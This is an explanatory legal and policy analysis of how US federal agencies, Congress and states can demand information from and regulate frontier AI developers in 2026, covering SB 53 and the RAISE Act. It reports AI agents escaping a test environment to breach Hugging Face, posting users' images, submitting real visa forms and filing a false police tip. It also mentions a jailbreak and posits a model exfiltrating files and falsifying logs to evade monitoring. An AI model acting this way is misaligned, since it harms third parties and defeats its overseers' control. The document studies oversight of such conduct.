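The FTC had demanded records from AI developers before, with few public results. In July 2023, the *Washington Post* published a 20-page CID that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. In it, the FTC asked about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people, and about a bug that had shown some users the titles of other people's chats and some of their payment details. The FTC also asked how OpenAI trained its models and assessed their risks before release. As far as the public record shows, no complaint or settlement followed.

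This may mean that OpenAI did nothing unlawful, that it fixed the problems, or that the agency lost interest. Outsiders can't tell which, because the FTC can close an investigation without explaining why, and the documents it collected stay confidential. For the same reasons, the public may not learn what happened from the 2026 investigation.

The 6(b) studies have been a little more informative. A study of investment deals between cloud companies and AI developers began in January 2024 and ended a year later with a staff report. The report described how the deals gave cloud companies rights over the developers and access to sensitive information, but it did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

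In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character Technologies, to report on chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they tested for harm to children, enforced age limits and made money from keeping users engaged. Anthropic was not among the seven. The orders were public, so parents and competitors could see what the FTC asked. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings so far.

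A 6(b) study of how frontier developers contain their models would complement the 2026 investigation well. It could also cover Google, Meta and xAI, and lead to a public report. But the report would take a year, and by then the companies would have replaced the systems it described.

### Which safety failures break consumer law?

Broken promises are the easiest case. If a developer told customers that it tested dangerous models in sealed environments while its staff knew that agents were getting out, that would be fairly ordinary deception. The FTC has long treated privacy policies as promises to customers, and it could treat a published safety framework the same way. An investigator would want to compare OpenAI's public statements about monitoring from late June 2026 with the internal messages about the alert of 27 June.

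The company's best defence would be that the statements weren't material. The FTC generally presumes that explicit claims matter to buyers, but a developer could respond that nobody chooses a chatbot because of its system card. This defence would work better when the customer uses ChatGPT for recipes than when the customer is a bank that chose a supplier for its security.

The FTC is also used to dealing with harm to a company's own users. The ChatGPT users whose 53 images OpenAI's agents posted online had not opted out of training, but that is not the same as agreeing to publication, and they could not have prevented it. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury, which, with so few images, would depend heavily on what was in them.

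The Hugging Face breach is a harder unfairness case because the victim had not bought anything from OpenAI in connection with the test, but that needn't defeat the case. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against a website that let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. Many of the people who lost money had never used the site. The FTC could argue that Hugging Face's users, or the Modal Labs customer whose systems the agents entered, are in a similar position.

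Testing a model's hacking ability helps people defend their networks, as OpenAI might argue, but the test would have been just as useful with the internet connection properly closed.

Ferguson had suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone, according to BNN Bloomberg. The principle is reasonable, but it sounds more like negligence law than consumer protection. According to Constantin, the FTC is examining whether the companies broke the FTC Act, which is a narrower question than whether they were careless.

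The FTC now seems unlikely to hold an AI developer responsible merely because a customer could misuse its model. In 2024, it issued an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. It set that order aside in December 2025, after the White House had told it to review past actions that might burden AI.

Consumer law is hardest to apply when a dangerous model has never left the company. If an unreleased model deceives the engineers who test it, or sabotages the code they ask it to write, no consumer has bought it and perhaps none has been harmed. The FTC could argue that injury is "likely", and its 1980 policy statement on unfairness counts a significant risk of concrete harm. But in a 2016 early ruling in the *LabMD* case, about a medical laboratory's data security, a federal appeals court doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood.

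This gap is serious because many of the gravest fears about AI concern unlikely disasters. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. A nuclear power regulator would act on odds like that, but the FTC would first have to persuade a judge that the disaster was likely and that the possible victims counted as injured consumers.

Even here, the FTC could probably ask for the records, because a developer's public claims about its internal safeguards are a plausible subject for a deception inquiry. The documents needed to check those claims would also reveal the danger. The FTC might therefore learn about a serious risk but have no good legal theory for ordering the company to fix it.

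### What an order can require

After an investigation, the Commission can act if it has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law. Most companies settle by accepting a consent order without admitting liability. The FTC takes public comments on the order for 30 days before deciding whether to make it final. A company that contests the case goes before an administrative law judge, then the Commission, and then a federal appeals court. The FTC can also ask a federal court directly for an injunction.

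A first violation of Section 5 usually carries no fine. To win money for injured consumers after an administrative case, the FTC has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Violating a final order can bring a fine, with a maximum in 2025 of about $53,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated an earlier FTC privacy order.

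FTC consent orders commonly last 20 years, and many require regular outside assessments. Such an order would be the closest thing to supervision of an AI developer that existing consumer law offers. It would cover only a company that the FTC had already accused, and its terms would depend on the accusation.

The FTC has also made companies destroy models. In 2021, it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about how it used their pictures, to delete face-recognition models developed with those pictures. Deleting a frontier model on the same grounds would destroy an enormous investment, so a developer would fight the order much harder than a small photo app did. The FTC would also need to link the deception to the model's training, and a model's escape during testing doesn't establish that link.

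An order telling a company to "make its AI safe" would also be too vague to enforce. In its final decision in *LabMD* (2018), the appeals court threw out an FTC order because the order told the laboratory to run a reasonable data-security programme without saying clearly what that meant. An order about AI would have to require specific actions, such as logging every connection out of the test environment or stopping a test within an hour of a certain kind of alert. Howell's complaint that inspectors have no settled standard for AI safety matters a lot when a judge has to decide whether a company has disobeyed an order.

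### What a company must tell investors

A developer that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, even if no investigator has asked for it. The statement covers the company's finances, main risks and significant legal proceedings, including any it knows the government is planning.

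Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October 2026, the same day the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. The company warned that the FTC investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, Curi reported. It also told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny.

A stock-market flotation may be as effective as a subpoena for getting information about an AI developer's unreleased models. Investors can sue over a false statement or misleading omission in a registration statement, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Lawyers and underwriters therefore have a strong reason to ask awkward questions before the sale, and they can ask about an unreleased model as easily as about a product.

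Securities law protects people who buy shares, so a company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, which can be very different from what a victim would. The person whose personal information an Anthropic model read in January 2026 would want to know about it, but someone valuing one of the largest share offerings in history might reasonably not care about the incident unless it suggested that more serious ones would follow.

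Listed companies file annual and quarterly reports. Since 2023, they have also had to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. This rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data. If a developer's AI agent escapes and hacks another listed company, the rule may require a report from that company but not from the developer.

The SEC can issue its own subpoenas when it suspects that a company has misled investors. In 2024, it fined two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. Alphabet and Meta, as listed companies, must file public reports and can't mislead investors. A private developer doesn't have to file public reports, but it still can't lie to the investors it raises money from.

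### What Congress can demand

Congress can ask about matters outside both consumer and securities law. The Supreme Court has long accepted that committees may compel evidence to help them write legislation. The questions must relate to a subject on which Congress could legislate, and in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) the Court warned committees against exposing people for the sake of exposure. With AI bills already before Congress, a committee could easily justify asking how OpenAI contains its unreleased models, without having to allege that anyone had broken the law.

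House Democrats sent both companies questions about their escaped agents in August 2026, as Constantin noted. The Democrats were in the minority, so the companies could decline to answer. Democrats won the November elections and take control of both houses in January 2027. Under recent House rules, most committee chairs could issue subpoenas without the other party's agreement. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

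A congressional committee can question executives in public and publish the documents it receives, so the public can learn much more from it than from a confidential FTC file. Publication is also riskier, because a committee that released OpenAI's full test records might give attackers instructions. Members of Congress have broad legal protection for what they disclose in their legislative work, so a developer would have to rely on their judgment to keep trade secrets or hacking methods private.

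Congress can struggle to enforce its subpoenas. Defying one is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. It charged Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, after he defied a House committee in 2021, but declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, whom the House had also held in contempt. In 2027, a Democratic committee would have to ask Trump's Justice Department to enforce its subpoenas. The committee could instead file a civil suit, but that can take months or years.

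## Can export controls and other security powers stand in for a regulator?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to get two of Anthropic's models off the market in an evening. The FTC would probably need months or years to win an order against an AI developer. Congress wrote export-control law to keep sensitive technology away from hostile countries. Since the June action, security officials have taken on some of the work an AI regulator might do, although Congress has never assigned it to them.

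### The voluntary framework

The administration had taken a much gentler approach on 2 June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in April, and the order gave security agencies 60 days to respond.

The agencies had to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer who joined could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. A draft from May had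 allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) agreed that the framework was voluntary in form, but pointed out how much machinery the government was building for it.

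The 30-day review period leads up to a planned release, so it would never have begun for the internal OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach.

### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company said it had to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone within hours. Guessing at users' nationalities would have been risky, because an individual who wilfully breaks export-control law can go to prison for up to 20 years.

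Commerce had used an "is informed" letter. Normally, an exporter checks public rules to see whether its product needs a licence for a given country. But Commerce can also inform one company by private letter that certain transactions now need a licence, effective immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had been nearly as broad as this one, which covered every foreign national.

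The government then eased its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Every organisation on the list was American, and Fable 5 stayed off the market.

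On 30 June, another letter lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that, as one side effect, the EU lost access to Mythos within days of Anthropic offering it in early June after weeks of negotiation.

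### What worried the government

Commerce published neither the letter nor its reasons. Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it four days later. The fullest defence of the letter came from David Sacks, the former White House adviser.

An Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

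Anthropic gave a very different account. It described a narrow jailbreak that exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities, and said the government had known about them before Fable's release. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same weaknesses.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the jailbreak. If Sacks was right, speed mattered a lot, and nobody would want Commerce to spend months consulting the public about a working cyber weapon. But a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the letter left American access legal. Rozenshtein pointed out that the ban also locked out foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards. Anthropic closed the hole by cutting everybody off, including Americans.

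Some critics suspect the government was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. That may reflect a grudge, or officials may have had a worrying jailbreak for only one model.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The letter rested partly on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an engineer from India who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to India even though nothing has left California, because the engineer could take the knowledge home.

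The rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable probably isn't a release. The model runs on servers that Anthropic controls. Users receive answers but never see the model's source code or its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

Commerce's rules support this reading. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

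Commerce could reply that access to a model leaks its technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this, so the worry is real. But the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make a chatbot's answers a release of technology when it doesn't make object code one.

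Rozenshtein suggested a better argument for the government. Export law defines "technology" to include information needed to develop controlled items, so an answer explaining how to build controlled hacking software might itself be an export. This theory would justify blocking those answers. It could justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

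The letter had other weaknesses. One of the rules it cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied equally to people outside that group, such as a Canadian nurse. In January the House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which suggests the House did not think the law already covered them.

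Commerce had a stronger legal case on Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who handled the weights. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The letter therefore had an apparent legal basis, and Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible. Still, Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented, and the doubters have the better argument about ordinary users.

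A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in federal court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide.

### Licensing without a licensing law

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release.

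Critics call this de facto licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The center is a progressive think tank critical of Trump, but it notes that experts across the political spectrum describe the system the same way.

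The letter is legally consistent with the executive order's promise not to create a licensing requirement, though the think tank sees a stark contradiction between them. The promise limits only what the order's section on frontier models authorises, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce could therefore impose a licence requirement under a different law ten days later, so the promise gives developers almost no protection.

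In a working licensing system, applicants know what they have to show and how long a decision will take, and those who are turned down get reasons and can appeal. Ordinary export licensing provides a fair amount of this. The Commerce Department normally has to decide an application or refer it upwards within 90 days, and an applicant facing refusal learns the reasons and gets a chance to respond.

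The June 2026 arrangements had almost none of these features. The government's test of hacking ability is classified, and the order does not define the standard for designating a model, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor observed. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and then declined to publish it.

The order also sets no time limit for the government to respond to a developer. The 30-day cap applies only to the government's early access, and officials may still not be satisfied when it ends. GPT-5.6 was held up for 12 days and Fable 5 was unavailable for 18, and neither company could have known in advance how long the delay or outage would last.

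A company has very few grounds for appeal. The order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. The export-control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a company would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

The critics who call this "licensing" are right that Anthropic and OpenAI had to wait for the government's permission, but a licence would have given them more protection. Officials need grounds to revoke a licence, and the two companies got their models back without that safeguard. It is also unclear how far the system extends. OpenAI formally agreed to its limited release, and although it must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic, nobody has shown that officials threatened it.

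A more basic problem with using export control as a substitute for a safety regulator is that it governs who receives a technology. OpenAI could have run the test that led to the Hugging Face breach with an entirely American staff and broken no export rule. The government also learned of the Fable jailbreak only because Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported it. An agency that depends on such tips will miss problems that nobody reports.

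### The Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration shifted its focus from releases to incidents. Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. An executive order issued alongside it rebranded AI as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026).

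On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

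The Force had its first case within days. During a test, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on the State Department's website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The State Department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

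Anthropic itself reported the incidents to the government. On 9 October the Force's leaders responded with a statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints in full. The leaders wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and cooperate with law enforcement. They added that this was "not optional" and that they would not tolerate delay.

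In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called it a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. But the statement did not define what counts as an incident or set a penalty for hiding one.

It also cited no statute. The leaders referred to a "critical national security obligation" and to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. The memorandum is apparently the September accord, which Trump has called "morally binding", a term usually used for promises that can't be enforced in court. The demand covered all AI companies, including those that had signed no agreement.

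A president can't create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Based on the public record, the October demand has no legal force of its own.

Companies may well obey it anyway. Ferguson's FTC sent out its civil investigative demands five days later, the Pentagon is a large customer, and Commerce has shown that it can act by letter. None of these powers requires companies to report incidents, but a company that stayed silent would have several reasons to worry.

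The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael was given the job of building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so the government had declared reporting compulsory before deciding how companies should do it. The next day, three federal agencies published their own voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents.

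By mid-November the Force was reportedly urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. The source, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, is a software vendor's news page, so the claim warrants some caution.

The Justice Department launched a separate Super Intelligence Task Force in November to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, Bonk (2026) reported in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. The June order had already directed prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it is much easier to apply to a criminal who uses an AI agent than to a developer whose agent escapes by accident.

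### The earlier duty to report

The federal government once tried to use a statute to require reports from AI developers. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct industry to meet defence needs and compel companies to provide information about what they can produce. President Biden relied on it in October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

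Biden's order applied to companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that California later adopted. They had to tell Commerce about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models do dangerous things. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as a legal briefing on Mondaq noted, and Commerce never finished the rule.

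Critics had objected that Congress passed the Act to secure supplies for national defence, not to check the safety of software. No court ruled on that objection. Still, Biden's order had a much stronger legal basis than the Force's demand, because the Act lets the government compel information and punish those who refuse.

The reporting duty also covered models that a company never meant to release, because it began with training. Under such a rule, Commerce might have learned that OpenAI had a research model that was good at hacking. But a quarterly report would probably have arrived too late to warn anyone about the alert of 27 June. Trump could restore the duty by executive order if Congress has kept the Act's information powers in force, which it renews for only a few years at a time. The next president could cancel the duty again.

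## What can US states demand of AI developers?

No federal law written for AI requires developers to report safety incidents. California has required these reports since January 2026, and New York will require them from 1 January 2027. An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). State attorneys general also have much older powers over charities and dishonest businesses, which have led to the biggest confrontations with OpenAI so far.

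### What California requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted statute, defines two tiers of company. A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model that uses more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

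Most of the Act concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

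A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses these risks, uses outside evaluators, protects its models' weights and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover models the developer uses only internally. The developer must follow its framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. But the Act sets no minimum standard for the framework's contents, so a developer can limit what the state can enforce by promising little.

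When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

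The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike the FTC, California does not need to show that a consumer was likely to be misled.

Developers don't have to publish a report on a model they haven't released. But every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This requirement covers models like the one behind the Hugging Face breach if they exceed the computing threshold. The company writes the summary itself and keeps the underlying records.

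California also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior at work if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

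This may be the most useful part of the Act for an investigator, because only OpenAI's staff could have reported the 27 June alert at the time. But an engineer who built the test environment but had no safety role would have to rely instead on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

The Act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, and for the smallest of them $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

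### What New York adds

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced most of the original text with wording from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts.

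The coverage thresholds and publication duties are nearly identical to California's. The text of the amended Act from the New York State Senate differs in other ways:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that it happened |
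| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Quarterly, or another schedule the office agrees to |
| Whistleblower protection | For safety staff | None in the Act |
| Registration | None | Renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | None in the Act | Yes |

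The Department of Financial Services regulates New York's banks and insurers. Its AI office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Developers will pay the office's costs in proportionate shares. Registration opened on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January.

New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current registration. Registering involves less scrutiny than licensing usually does. The form covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people. It need not include anything about safety, and the Act gives the office no stated ground for rejecting a complete form. A company that refuses to register owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000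 a year, plus its unpaid share of the costs.

The office will publish a list of registered companies, so outsiders will have less need to guess which ones the law covers.

The office's power to add reporting duties matters more, because it could, for example, require developers to send it information after an incident without waiting for the legislature. Spangler reports that Hochul has said the state could also require a "kill switch". But the additional requirements allowed by the Act cover only reporting and publication, so a kill switch would probably need a new law. A proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would go much further, adding independent, state-licensed audits and possible limits on computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

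New York's financial regulator can impose only the registration penalties itself. For anything else, the attorney general has to sue. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to lead this work (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

### One incident under both laws

Suppose a large developer is using an unreleased frontier model to write code, partly in New York. The model copies some of its working files to an outside server, then edits the logs to hide the transfer from the monitoring team. Nobody is hurt. By noon on Wednesday 3 March 2027, engineers know the logs are false.

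The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". Both Acts define that as any of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

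The false logs could count as deception, but the company's lawyers might argue that hiding a few files is far less serious than killing 50 people. The company makes the initial decision, and if it decides wrongly, officials may never find out.

If the incident qualifies, the company must report it to New York by noon on Saturday 6 March. California's deadline is 18 March, assuming the company "discovered" the incident on the Wednesday. If the outside server belonged to a hospital and patients were in imminent danger, both laws would require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

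The incident report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A paragraph might be enough, and the company doesn't have to attach the logs. The company may correct the report later, but neither Act requires it to.

Officials in both states must then review the report. New York's office can send questions to the contact person named in the company's registration, and must consider passing the report to the attorney general. California can share it with other state agencies or the federal government. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed circulating New York's reports among states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

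Neither Act requires the company to hand over its logs if officials ask for them, though New York could adopt a rule on this. If the company refused, the attorneys general could use their general power to subpoena businesses they suspect of breaking the law, so the reports are mostly useful as tips.

Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, so the public won't see them. But each state must publish anonymised, aggregated information every year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

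SB 53's definition of an incident also probably doesn't cover the most notorious AI incident of 2026, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The breach caused no known injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it to California only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and breaking out of a test environment isn't obviously deception.

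California's attorney general might have a stronger case based on OpenAI's framework. If OpenAI had promised in the framework to investigate alerts properly and then failed to, the attorney general could sue over the broken commitment even if the breach itself was not reportable.

### What officials still cannot do

Neither Act lets officials enter a developer's offices, test a model, copy its weights, block a release on safety grounds or halt a dangerous experiment. New York assigned oversight to a department that examines banks, but the RAISE Act does not give it the power to examine AI developers.

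In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system of independent safety audits, StateScoop reports. The auditors will be much more useful if they can see full test records instead of the summaries that companies already send.

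### OpenAI's charitable origins

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has given two state attorneys general more influence over its structure than any AI law has. A charity has no owners who could sue its directors for giving away its assets, so attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had this power.

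In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of its business. After talks with the two attorneys general, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The revised restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding. The main conditions were:

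- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but only observes the company's. Within a year, the foundation needed at least two directors who were not on the company's board.
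- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The third condition is unusual because no state AI law contains a power to stop a release. But a committee inside OpenAI holds that power. When the deal closed, the foundation's and the company's boards had almost the same members, so the committee's independence depended heavily on its chair.

To monitor the company, the attorneys general rely on the notice requirement and their ordinary powers over charities. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. California law lets the attorney general demand documents and testimony to check whether a charity is pursuing its purpose, without first finding a misled consumer. Bonta's office could therefore ask whether anyone told the safety committee about the alert of 27 June, and what the committee did about it.

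The attorneys general had the most leverage before the deal closed, when an objection could have delayed it or led to a court fight. Other states cannot use the same approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, because no charity controls those companies.

### Who can enforce a public-benefit charter?

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware public-benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. At least every two years, the company must report to shareholders on how it has promoted that benefit. It doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

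Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. So if Anthropic completes its stock market listing, far more investors will be able to sue. They would still probably lose, because the law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve.

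Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's charter to sue over the breach, because directors owe no such duty to outsiders. A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped the status by May 2024. Investigators can use the status to see what a company has promised, but it is a poor substitute for regulation.

### The lawsuits of October 2026

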